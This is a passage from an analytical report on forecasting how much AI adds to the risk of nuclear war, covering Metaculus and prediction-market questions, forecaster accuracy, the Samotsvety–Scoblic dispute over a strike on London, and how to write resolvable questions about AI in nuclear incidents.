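Forecasts in the 2022 tournament closed a month before ChatGPT appeared. On public forecasting platforms, people can revise their answers while a question is open, so their forecasts can take newer AI into account. Most of the questions closest to AI and nuclear war are on Metaculus, a website where anyone can give probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. When a contract that pays a dollar if a nuclear weapon detonates sells for 22 cents, readers usually take the probability of a detonation to be about 22%.

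### The 2022 project on AI in nuclear command

The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the 2025 NC3 exercise, worked with Metaculus in 2022 on forecasts about the United States and China. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*. They wanted to help diplomats choose confidence-building measures, steps that reduce uncertainty between rival states.

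The institute began by imagining worst cases and working out which trends would have to converge to produce them. It then wrote questions about those trends with Metaculus, and nuclear and policy specialists advised the forecasters. Metaculus didn't use its general public for this. It used its "Pro Forecasters", whose records put them in the top 2% on the site. These are their median answers:

| Outcome before 2028 | Median |
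|---|---|
| A neural network is an essential part of US NC3, and the public knows by 2038 | 20% |
| The same for China | 15% |
| Chinese military action in foreign or contested territory, with at least five deaths | 27% |
| An air or sea incident between the US and China, with military casualties | 19% |
| A Chinese nuclear test | 8% |
| China abandons its policy of never using nuclear weapons first | 5% |

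Under the first two answers, a network would count if it helped to plan missile trajectories, choose or rank targets, remove noise from signals or resist jamming, even if an older system checked its results. The list omits deciding whether an attack is under way and advising leaders, two uses that worried workshop participants much more. The forecasters expected limited uses, such as noise removal, with a conventional system running alongside.

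They also thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks, because it has made AI a strategic priority and has fewer old systems to replace. China's figure is lower only because its adoption would also have to become public knowledge.

Some other questions were about indirect signs. Wehsener and colleagues thought putting weapons on unmanned naval vessels might signal greater openness to military AI. The forecasters' median date for this was September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China. They also expected China's share of the most cited AI research to grow from about 24% in 2021 to 30% in 2027.

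The forecasters estimated 27% and 19% on the two questions about clashes. For the 27% estimate, they started from past fighting, including on the Indian border. Several expected China to try to take Taiwanese territory eventually, but thought its navy and dependence on exports made this less likely within five years. For the 19% estimate, they weighed growing military activity in the South China Sea against the increasing use of drones, since shooting down a drone causes no military casualties.

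The median forecaster's 5% for China abandoning no first use also means they can't have put the probability of a deliberate Chinese nuclear first strike above 5%. Under the question's rules, a first strike would count as abandoning the policy unless there was strong evidence that it wasn't deliberate. Their probability for a deliberate strike was probably much lower than 5%, because a formal statement would also count, and some forecasters imagined China changing its policy to deter countries that might help Taiwan. But the rules use Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's definition of "deliberate", so they could exclude a launch caused by a false warning from AI.

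### Why the answers don't give a probability of AI-caused war

These answers could be linked into a chain in which AI enters NC3, an incident at sea starts a crisis, the AI makes a mistake and someone launches. If the first two steps were independent, the chance of both a known neural network in US NC3 (20%) and an incident with China (19%) would be 3.8%.

The two events probably aren't independent, because a more hostile relationship could make both more likely. From the two figures alone, the probability that both happen could be anywhere from zero to 19%. Even if both happen, the incident could come in 2023 and the network in 2027, in which case the network would have played no part in the crisis.

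The bigger problem is that nobody asked the forecasters how likely such an incident is to lead to nuclear war. Someone who thinks one in 50 would do so gets a 0.08% chance of nuclear war from the 3.8%, while someone who thinks one in 5,000 would gets 0.0008%. The result depends far more on this assumption than on the forecasters' answers.

Even a complete chain would only give the probability of a nuclear war during which AI was part of NC3. To estimate AI's effect, the same forecasters would also have to estimate the chance that the same incident leads to war without the neural network. The chain also leaves out every other way AI could lead to nuclear war, such as Russia fearing for its mobile missiles, so a low result wouldn't show that AI adds little to the risk.

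The project was meant to find points where diplomacy could help. A forecast that an incident is more likely than a change in nuclear doctrine is still useful for that, whether or not the two probabilities can be multiplied together.

### Metaculus questions on deterrence and nuclear use

Several questions open to all Metaculus users are more directly related to the subject. The table gives the most recent available value for each, with its date.

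| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence no longer holds five years after AGI | 30% | 34 | October 2025 |
| World War III happens within five years of AGI | 8% | 60 | October 2025 |
| The first non-test detonation of a state's weapon by 2050, if any, is accidental or unauthorised | 10% | 19 | November 2025 |
| The first offensive detonation by a state by 2050, if any, is inadvertent | 21% | 21 | November 2025 |
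| Someone detonates a nuclear weapon as an act of war by 2050 | 25% | 501 | November 2025 |
| A global catastrophe, if one occurs, is due to nuclear war | 22% | 272 | 2025 |
| A global catastrophe, if one occurs, is due to an AI failure | 25% | 468 | June 2026 |

The first of these questions, will_aldred's (2024) *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* on Metaculus, has the most direct link to AI. The 30% forecast is high, but it is the probability that deterrence stops working, which could happen without a war. One country could become able to disarm its rivals and might never need to attack.

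An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that this would still be dangerous because, if AGI threatened deterrence, countries would take great risks to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike, no matter who had built AGI first.

If a world war could only happen after deterrence had failed, the 8% forecast would mean that a world war follows at most 8/30, or 27%, of deterrence failures. This estimate is very rough because different people answered the two questions and a world war need not be nuclear. A year earlier, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* had a median of 10% from 36 people. To estimate AI's effect from either the 8% or the 10%, we would need the same people's forecast for a five-year period without AGI.

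### How the first detonation might happen

Metaculus' *If there's a non-test detonation of a state's nuclear weapon by 2050* (2021) and its companion question on inadvertent use help estimate what share of first detonations would be accidental or unauthorised, inadvertent, or deliberate. If 10% are accidental or unauthorised, and 21% of the rest are inadvertent, then about 19% of the total are inadvertent and 71% are deliberate.

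The answers that Williams and colleagues collected in 2024 can be split in the same way, by dividing the median chance of each kind of detonation before 2030 by the sum of the three. The shares are 8% accidental, 15% inadvertent and 77% deliberate for superforecasters, and 30%, 39% and 30% for nuclear experts. The Metaculus users are much closer to the superforecasters. That may be partly luck, since there were about twenty people on each question, and the Metaculus questions run to 2050 rather than 2030. But it fits the general pattern that practised forecasters worry less than nuclear experts about launches by mistake.

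This also suggests a limit on two of the channels, false warnings and launches by an AI system itself. Even if AI caused every accidental, unauthorised or inadvertent detonation, it would account for only 29% of all first detonations through these channels. Its actual share would be lower, since people and older machines also make mistakes. But the limit doesn't cover AI that makes deliberate attacks more likely, and it applies only to the first weapon used, not to wars that kill millions.

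### Nuclear use by 2050

*Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war* (tetraspace, 2020) is by far the most popular of the nuclear questions. Its forecast of 25% is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.2% a year from late 2025. Earlier, when 441 people had answered on Metaculus, the median was 20% and the mean was 28.8%, so a minority of forecasters must have given much higher answers.

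The 500 forecasters' answer doesn't fit well with others on the same site. In November 2025, 176 users gave a 75% chance that no nuclear weapon would go off before 2035 except in a test, or a 25% chance that at least one would. In June 2026, Metaculus showed a 5% chance of a non-test detonation before 2030. Together, these forecasts imply a risk of roughly 1.5% a year until 2030, 4.6% a year from 2030 to 2035 and almost nothing for the following 15 years.

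The jump in the early 2030s almost certainly results from combining answers that different people gave in different months, rather than from an expected effect of AI. The 2050 question covers only acts of war, while the other two include accidents, but this difference hardly changes the result if about a tenth of detonations are accidents. In another question, 150 users gave a median of 1.02 for the number of weapons that countries or groups will detonate offensively by 2050. Taken literally, this means about an even chance of at least one such detonation, twice the 25%.

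### Splitting a catastrophe by cause

In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), a global catastrophe is the loss of at least 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament. The series has a question on each possible cause. In August 2025, the forecast for an AI failure was 28%, with the middle half of forecasters between 13% and 54%. By June 2026, the forecast had fallen to 25%.

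An older, undated copy of the series has the full set of answers, which add up to 132%: 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 21% for other causes, 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change or geoengineering and 3% for nanotechnology.

The wording of a question determines whether a nuclear war brought about by AI counts as a nuclear catastrophe, an AI catastrophe or both. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition of an AI failure as a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". If an AI system launched the weapons itself, most people would probably call AI the principal cause. AI's role is much less clear if leaders started the war after bad advice from AI, and a war over submarines exposed by AI would probably count only as nuclear.

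Forecasters who agree about the world can therefore give different answers. For example, 100 possible catastrophes might include 30 nuclear wars, 10 of them started by AI, and 25 AI disasters of other kinds. A forecaster who classifies catastrophes by what kills people would answer 30% for nuclear war and 25% for AI. One who classifies them by what started them would answer 20% and 35%, and one who counts the 10 AI-started wars in both categories would answer 30% and 35%. AI started a third of the nuclear wars in all three cases, but readers couldn't work that out from the answers alone.

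The extra 32 percentage points in the older copy are more likely to come from differences between forecasters than from counting nuclear wars caused by AI twice. Each question has its own forecasters, and nothing forces their answers to add up to 100%. Double counting could account for up to 30 points, but only if AI were behind nearly all nuclear catastrophes. In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the creator of the series, one reader also points out that the questions have different forecasters, and another notes that more than one catastrophe could happen by 2100.

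The post also gives probabilities for each catastrophe by 2100, which Metaculus calculated by giving more weight to forecasters with better records. In June 2022, they were 3.06% for AI and 1.87% for nuclear war. In September 2023, after ChatGPT's release, they were 6.16% and 2.86%. The nuclear figure may have risen along with the AI figure because forecasters feared that AI would cause nuclear war, but the rise might equally reflect the war in Ukraine or a change in who was answering. Unlike the Metaculus forecasters, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe.

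Some questions on Manifold, where people bet with play money, deal with the problem more explicitly. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* is about at least a million deaths. Its rules exclude deaths from human decisions in which AI is only a tool, and give war as an example, so most of the ways AI could contribute to nuclear war would not count. *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* lists "Nuclear" and "AI" as competing answers and defines both so broadly that a nuclear explosion caused by a faulty AI system would seem to fit either.

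### Prediction markets in 2025 and 2026

Prediction-market questions about nuclear weapons get more attention than those on Metaculus, but they have even less to do with AI. In March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Polymarket announced on social media that its traders saw a 22% chance of a nuclear detonation that year. According to Futurism's *Polymarket Quietly Takes Down Bet On Nuclear Detonation*, daily trading had risen from $10,000 on the Friday before the strikes to almost $244,000 the following Tuesday. Polymarket removed the market within a day of the announcement.

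Tests and accidents count under the contract rules given on Struct's third-party page, *Nuclear weapon detonation by December 31*, so the 22% was not the probability of nuclear war. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated* (2025) also includes tests. Questions that exclude tests, such as Manifold's *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026* (53 traders), have much lower probabilities.

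| Platform | What counts before 2027 | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | Any nuclear detonation, including tests | 29% | December 2025 |
| Polymarket | Any nuclear detonation, including tests | 22% | March 2026 |
| Metaculus | Any detonation except tests | 2% | June 2026 |
| Manifold | A deliberate attack, not in retaliation | 2% | May 2026 |

Some of the risk had already passed when the later forecasts were made, but most of the gap must come from nuclear tests. Markets covering longer periods have even fewer traders. Manifold's *Nuclear war in next 5 years?*, which covers an attack that kills at least one person by July 2030, had 22 traders in October 2025 and stood at 10%.

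INFER, a crowd forecasting programme at the University of Maryland, later moved to RAND, which has since closed it. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 409 questions. In June 2025, a user proposed the question *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (RAND, 2025). The page shows 50% for both "yes" and "no", but these are starting values on a proposal awaiting review, not a crowd forecast.

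### How much weight the figures can bear

Too few people answered the questions closest to AI. With 19 or 34 forecasters, a few newcomers with strong opinions can move the result, and nobody selected these forecasters for their knowledge of nuclear weapons or their forecasting records, whereas Metaculus did so for the 2022 project. Markets have a similar problem. Struct's page for the Polymarket contract on a nuclear detonation in 2026 shows 365 traders, while its *Nuclear weapon detonation in 2025?* page shows 6,173. Dustin Gouker, a market analyst, warned in The Daily Dot's *Polymarket quietly pulls nuclear detonation prediction market* that a thinly traded market can send false signals. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that Polymarket archived the contract in a way that removed its record from the site, so the prices will be hard to check later.

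Scoring gives forecasters little incentive to answer questions about the distant future carefully. One comment on the Ragnarök post quotes a half-joking strategy for a question on human extinction, of giving the lowest possible probability because nobody will be around to lose points if extinction happens. Another commenter replied that this strategy hardly benefits anyone, estimating a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100, a 1% chance that a given user is alive, and a 15% chance that such a user still cares about the score, or about one in ten thousand altogether. If these estimates are right, the scoring gives people almost no reason to cheat on these questions or to think hard about them.

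Prediction markets that use real money can also overstate small risks. Suppose the true chance of a nuclear attack this year is 0.5% and the market price implies 2%. A trader who bets against the attack pays 98 cents for a contract that will probably return a dollar in December, an expected profit of about 1.5%. Many savings accounts pay more, so the price can stay four times too high. For a question that closes in 2050, the trader's money would be tied up for decades. Bets on the worst outcomes also may never pay out. On Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which had seven traders and a price of 5%, one commenter pointed out that the market could only settle if AI killed half a billion people without disrupting Manifold.

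Platforms do better with questions that a public document can settle within a few years. On Metaculus, 41 forecasters gave a 78% chance that the next US Nuclear Posture Review would affirm by 2024 that only humans may authorise nuclear use (*By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm*, 2021), and it did so in October 2022. On a similar question, 79 forecasters gave a 1% chance that Russia would publicly affirm the same principle (*By 2024, will Russia clearly and publicly affirm*), and Russia did not. These forecasts cover only what governments will say, not how they will use AI.

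The 25% forecast for nuclear use by 2050 reasonably summarizes what several hundred interested people think about the total risk, but it is far too imprecise to show how much of that risk comes from AI. If AI accounted for 20% of the risk, its share would be five percentage points, and forecasts on two copies of the same question have already differed by that much.

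## How accurate the forecasters have been

Some forecasts on AI progress, climate technology and a handful of nuclear questions are now old enough to compare with events. Nobody can yet score a forecast of how much AI adds to the probability of nuclear war, but errors on these other questions give some idea of how far to trust such a forecast.

### The 2022 tournament three years later

Of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (apparently counting each date separately), 38 had known answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A comparison group of educated members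 of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change, and predicting that the current trend will continue. Both rules do well when most questions are about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. This is mildly reassuring about published medians for nuclear risk, although a method that works because little changes is a poor guide to the effect of a new technology.

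Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
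| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who expected slow progress in general would have made all four mistakes, so they are not independent. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The actual results fell far out in the upper tail of their forecasts.

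The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some new technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.6 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no sign that participants who were more accurate on short-range questions gave higher or lower forecasts of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore give no reason to favor either the nuclear experts' forecast of an 8% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 or the superforecasters' forecast of 4%.

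### Nuclear questions with known answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no separate score for nuclear questions, but several nuclear forecasts are easy to check. In 2022 the institute asked for the probability that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024. The median answer was 1.5% among superforecasters and 2% among the four nuclear experts who answered, and no such attack happened. Both groups correctly expected nine nuclear-armed states at the end of 2024.

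Researchers often grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The table also includes three other questions: Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 September 2025, will Russia or Belarus detonate a nuclear device*, which covers detonations outside their own territory; Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions* (2021); and the 1997 question from Tetlock and colleagues about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. Each score uses the group's median, mean or crowd forecast.

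| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 by end of 2024 | Superforecasters, 1.5% | No | 0.0002 |
| Same question | Nuclear experts, 2% | No | 0.0004 |
| Russian or Belarusian detonation abroad before September 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| US review says only humans may authorise nuclear use | 78% | Yes | 0.048 |
| Nuclear use in combat within 25 years of 1997 | Experts, 11% | No | 0.012 |
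| Same question | Non-experts, 18% | No | 0.032 |

Only one of the events in the table happened, and the forecast for it received the worst score even though it was sensible. On the other questions, someone who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could have got a perfect score by giving each event a probability of zero.

Forecasters also did well on the size of the world's nuclear arsenals, which changes slowly. Stevens (2021), in *How many nuclear weapons will states possess on December 31, 2023*, asked Metaculus users for the total. They forecast 12,700, which was 1.5% above the actual total of 12,512.

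The best evidence that nuclear expertise improves nuclear forecasts is much older. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. India, Pakistan and North Korea later did so. Experts on nuclear weapons were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 for non-experts. Both groups overestimated how far the weapons would spread, but the experts overestimated it less. However, specialists in secession and border disputes were no better than non-experts at predicting which borders would change.

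The study included only 15 nuclear experts across the two years, and Tetlock and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Still, it makes sense that specialists would do well on this question, since they know which countries have weapons programmes. That knowledge is less useful for predicting whether a leader will use a weapon, and of little use for predicting what AI will do.

Other forecasts will take longer to score. The 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues included five questions about warhead numbers, conflict deaths and treaty signatories in 2025 and 2026, but they published their results in October 2024. Most of these quantities change slowly, so the accuracy of the forecasts will mainly reflect whether participants knew the figures at the time of the survey.

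The 2022 NC3 project's median dates for armed unmanned vessels were September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China. Both dates have passed, but Wehsener and colleagues published too early to report what happened. A median date also can't be simply right or wrong, because the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the event will come later. The project's question about neural networks in US NC3 could stay open until 2038, the deadline for the information to become public.

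### Why a good record says little about nuclear war

Forecasters measure their accuracy by making many predictions and comparing the probabilities they gave with how often the events happened. If someone gives 10% on each of 100 unrelated questions, about ten of the events should happen. This works badly for rare events. If 100 unrelated events each have a 1% probability, there is a 37% chance that none of them happen. If each has a 0.2% probability, that chance is 82%. Seeing no events in 100 questions is therefore only weak evidence about which forecast is better, and nobody has 100 unrelated questions about nuclear war to learn from.

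If there is no nuclear catastrophe by 2045, we will have learned little about which forecasts in the 2024 survey were more accurate. The experts gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by then, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If a reader starts out thinking the two figures are equally likely to be right, and no such catastrophe occurs, their confidence in the superforecasters' figure would rise from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or 51%. At these rates, it would take about 1,150 years without such a catastrophe to favour the superforecasters by ten to one.

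When Tetlock and colleagues rescored their old forecasts as though a nuclear war had happened before 2022, the experts' advantage over non-experts disappeared. In 1997, the experts had put the probability of nuclear use by 2022 at 11% on average, and the non-experts at 18%. Because no one used a nuclear weapon, the experts scored better. If someone had used one in 2021, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.79 against 0.67 (lower is better), although neither group's knowledge or reasoning would have been any different.

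The time horizon is another problem because, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, most of the evidence for skilled forecasting comes from questions about the next one to six months. Superforecasters' records on elections or ceasefires show that they weigh evidence carefully and avoid overconfidence, which should help with nuclear risk too, but don't show that they can tell a 1% risk over two decades from a 5% one.

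### The 2022 dispute over a strike on London

In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that someone who stayed in London would die from a nuclear weapon in the next month. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America, published a critique with his own estimates. Samotsvety had divided the problem into steps, so the two sides could see where they disagreed.

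| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO kills someone within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, a well-informed resident has not escaped | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| If so, the resident dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Chance of death within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

For the first step, Scoblic started from the chance of a conventional war, because there is more historical evidence about those. He estimated a 5% chance of one between Russia and NATO within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear, which gives 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month. He also disputed Samotsvety's claim that new ways to calm a crisis had made the world safer since the Cold War. The group's example, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, dates from 1963, and several arms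 control treaties had since collapsed.

He objected mainly to the 18%, which implies an 82% chance that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would not reach London. But strategists have argued since the early Cold War about whether anyone could contain such a war. He also pointed out that Russian doctrine includes strikes on political centres.

Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere replied for Samotsvety that their readers were unusually likely to leave early, some of them with a list of warning signs prepared in advance. They also objected to an earlier estimate of 0.38% a year for a US-Russian nuclear war, which Scoblic had discussed as a baseline, because it was an arithmetic mean of several forecasts and a few high answers can dominate such a mean. A geometric mean of the odds would give 0.13%. They thought these two points explained the whole difference.

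Scoblic accepted the point about averaging and agreed that people who had chosen warning signs in advance would be more likely to escape. But he derived his 1.25% from the chance of a conventional war, so correcting the baseline wouldn't directly change it. If both sides use a 25% chance of failing to escape, Scoblic's final estimate is still more than five times higher, mostly because of the step about London.

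On that step, Yagudin and Sempere argued that not knowing the answer is no reason to say 50%. If a war could end in four ways and there is no reason to think any is more likely than the others, each should get 25%. Scoblic replied that the result depends on how someone divides the possibilities. A strike on London looks very unlikely if containment in one region of Ukraine, in all of Ukraine and in its neighbours are counted as separate outcomes. He is right, but his objection applies equally to a starting point of 50%.

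The two sides also disagreed about whether past near misses could make up for the lack of data on nuclear wars. A commenter who listed 16 near misses since 1953 applied Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after it has happened s times in n trials. This gives about a 24% chance of a near miss each year and a 6% chance that a near miss ends in a detonation, or about a 1.4% chance of a detonation each year. When Samotsvety suggested such methods, Scoblic asked whether anyone had tested them on rare events. The calculation also treats every near miss as equally dangerous and assumes that future warning systems will fail about as often as past ones, though new AI systems could make failures more or less frequent.

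London wasn't attacked, so both forecasts have almost perfect scores. The exchange was still useful because it showed that the fifteenfold difference between the forecasts came mainly from disagreement over one old question about nuclear strategy.

### The Carnegie workshops

Kwong and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studied disagreements about escalation more systematically. In 2024 they held one-day workshops on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Scoblic was one of the 36 participants, who included skilled forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on the countries involved.

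Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would climb from each level to the next:

- 100 more people die.
- The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
- The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
- The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
- The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state.

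They could also add probabilities for skipping levels. They discussed how escalation might happen but kept their numbers private to avoid copying each other.

For one crisis with China, participants' estimates of the chance of an all-out nuclear war spanned twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures implied an all-out war after about 11 seconds, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. The range is so wide partly because small disagreements about each step multiply. Giving each of the five steps a 10% chance produces an estimate of one in 100,000, while giving each a 1% chance produces one in ten billion.

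Participants said in discussion that escalation was hard to predict, but they typically gave estimates that implied a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out war would follow the route they considered most likely. They disagreed about which route that was, with between five and eight different favourites for each crisis, so at least some of this confidence must have been misplaced. Their field of expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

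In about two-thirds of cases, the answers implied that a nuclear war would most likely end after the adversary's first regional use of a nuclear weapon, and that an attack reaching a US state was the least likely outcome. This is closer to Samotsvety's view than to Scoblic's. However, Kwong and colleagues counted even a remote test abroad as use, which makes restraint afterwards more plausible.

The workshops didn't test anyone's accuracy, since none of these crises has happened. Kwong and colleagues blame the disagreement on poor understanding of escalation rather than on forecasting as a method, and they don't recommend giving up forecasting. They advise forecasters to state their uncertainty prominently and round their estimates to one significant figure, or perhaps to the nearest order of magnitude. They want intelligence agencies to show leaders the range of individual estimates behind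 any agreed figure, and leaders to ask their advisers which route to war they consider most likely. They also suggest asking wargame participants for probabilities during the game.

Williams and colleagues argue for precise numerical forecasts. They cite a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%, and a study that found forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them into broad ranges. The forecasts in that study came from a large geopolitical tournament, where forecasters could learn from results, so the study doesn't show that the second digit of a nuclear forecast is informative.

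Rounding to the nearest order of magnitude would, however, hide AI's effect. If the risk is 4% without AI and 5% with it, both round to 10%. It would be better to ask each forecaster how much AI changes their own estimate. The workshops give this idea some support. Kwong and colleagues calculated how much a 1% cut in the probability of each step would reduce the chance of an all-out war, and the three workshops ranked the steps fairly similarly even though they disagreed hugely about the total. Some of the agreement comes from the way Kwong and colleagues defined the measure, which favours the later steps.

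### Checks within the 2024 survey

Researchers can also check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other. In the first part of the 2024 survey, participants gave their probability of a nuclear catastrophe, the chance of some event before 2030, and their probability of catastrophe with and without that event. If the forecasts are consistent, the overall probability of catastrophe equals the average of the probabilities with and without the event, weighted by the chance that the event happens or doesn't.

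Williams and colleagues found that 50 of the 151 participants gave at least one incoherent forecast. Each participant answered questions on about 16 topics, so even a low error rate could produce this result. If participants had a one-in-40 chance of making a mistake on each topic, about a third of them would make at least one.

Even one such mistake can ruin an estimate of AI's share. In the earlier example, a forecaster puts the probability of nuclear war at 5% overall, and at 15% if an AI development with a 10% chance happens. To be consistent, the forecaster should say about 3.9% if it doesn't happen. If the forecaster says 6% instead, AI's share is 22% when calculated from the 5% and the 15%, 13% from the 15% and the 6%, and −20% from the 5% and the 6%, which would mean that AI lowers the risk.

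The other check was how well participants predicted the median expert's forecast of catastrophe. The third of experts who were worst at this had a median forecast of 25%, while the other two thirds had medians of 0.5% and 2% respectively. Without the worst third, the experts' median would be between 0.5% and 2%, close to the superforecasters' 1%. Much of the gap between experts and superforecasters therefore comes from experts who misjudged their colleagues' views, though they may still be right about the risk.

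### Why errors about AI matter most for AI's share

Underestimating AI progress may barely change a forecast of total nuclear risk while making the estimate of AI's share much too low. Suppose again that the true risk is 4% without AI and 5% with it. A forecaster who gets the 4% right but expects only half of AI's effect puts the total at 4.5%. That is only 10% too low, but it implies that AI's share of the risk is 11% (0.5/4.5) instead of 20% (1/5). In general, if AI's true share is s and the forecaster misses a fraction u of its effect, the total is too low by a fraction su, and the estimated share is s(1 − u)/(1 − su).

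A forecaster who ignored AI would put the total probability of nuclear war at 4% and AI's share at zero. Nobody would notice the mistake from the total, because experts' estimates of it differ by far more than one percentage point. Nobody would notice it from decades of good scores on nuclear questions either.

Forecasts of the risk without AI can't be scored, because AI already exists. Conditional forecasts often have this problem. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Kwong and colleagues cite, US intelligence agencies estimated in 2022 that Vladimir Putin was 50% likely to order tactical nuclear strikes if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew the troops, so the estimate can't be checked.

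Faster progress than forecasters expected could make AI's share of the risk either higher or lower than they thought. If AI mostly helps crews recognise false alarms, for example, faster progress could make the share more negative. High scores on mathematics problems also don't mean that armed forces will put the same systems into NC3, and specialists expect any such adoption to be slow. The tournament's teams listed the effect of transformative AI on nuclear risk among their uncertainties.

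The errors weaken one argument that AI accounts for only a small share of the risk of nuclear war. In 2022, superforecasters saw almost no chance of an AI catastrophe before 2030 and gave a 1% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by then, compared with 9% among experts. They also underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, so their low estimates of AI risk before 2030 deserve less weight than their general record would suggest.

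The nuclear experts' answers in the 2024 survey imply a larger AI share of nuclear risk than the superforecasters' answers do. The tournament doesn't show that the nuclear experts' answers are more reliable, because the people who did better on AI there were AI experts. Nobody has tested how well nuclear experts predict AI progress.

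## Writing a question about AI's role in a nuclear incident that can be settled

Forecasters can build a track record on AI and nuclear risk only if outsiders can later settle the questions. The question writer has to decide what counts as AI, how serious an incident must be, whether AI must have caused it, and who will judge the answer and when. Armed forces keep most of the evidence secret, and a large enough war might leave nobody to judge the answer.

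### What counts as AI

In the 2022 NC3 project, Wehsener and colleagues used a narrow technical definition. They asked only about artificial neural networks, which learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote, and the network had to be essential to one of the functions on a fixed list. An engineer with access to the software could check both conditions, so two honest judges would rarely disagree. But the list may omit a function that turns out to matter in an incident.

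The definition in US law is much broader and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Read literally, it could include Cold War early-warning software, because a program that infers a missile launch from a flash of infrared light is making a prediction. Almost every computer-generated false alarm would then count as an AI false alarm, and readers would learn little about newer technology from the answers.

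A workable compromise is to count as AI any system whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data. This includes neural networks and whatever replaces them, but excludes older software that follows hand-written rules.

### What counts as an incident

Nuclear incidents range in severity from false alarms to heightened alerts, launches and detonations. The less serious ones happen often enough for forecasters to learn from the results, but they are also easier to hide.

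Even for ordinary close calls, the estimated probability depends heavily on the definition. Williams and colleagues gave participants in the 2024 survey six published lists. The longest has 24 close calls between 1956 and 2016, or about one every two and a half years. The shortest, by the French strategist Bruno Tertrais, has three between 1945 and 2017, or about one every 24 years, because it includes only cases where someone very seriously considered using nuclear weapons. If close calls happened at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years would be 86% based on the longest list and 19% based on the shortest.

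People who track AI failures also disagree about what counts as an incident. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two definitions. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". Another collection, AIAAIC, includes only events that become public, so a false alarm that was kept secret wouldn't count as an incident under its definition.

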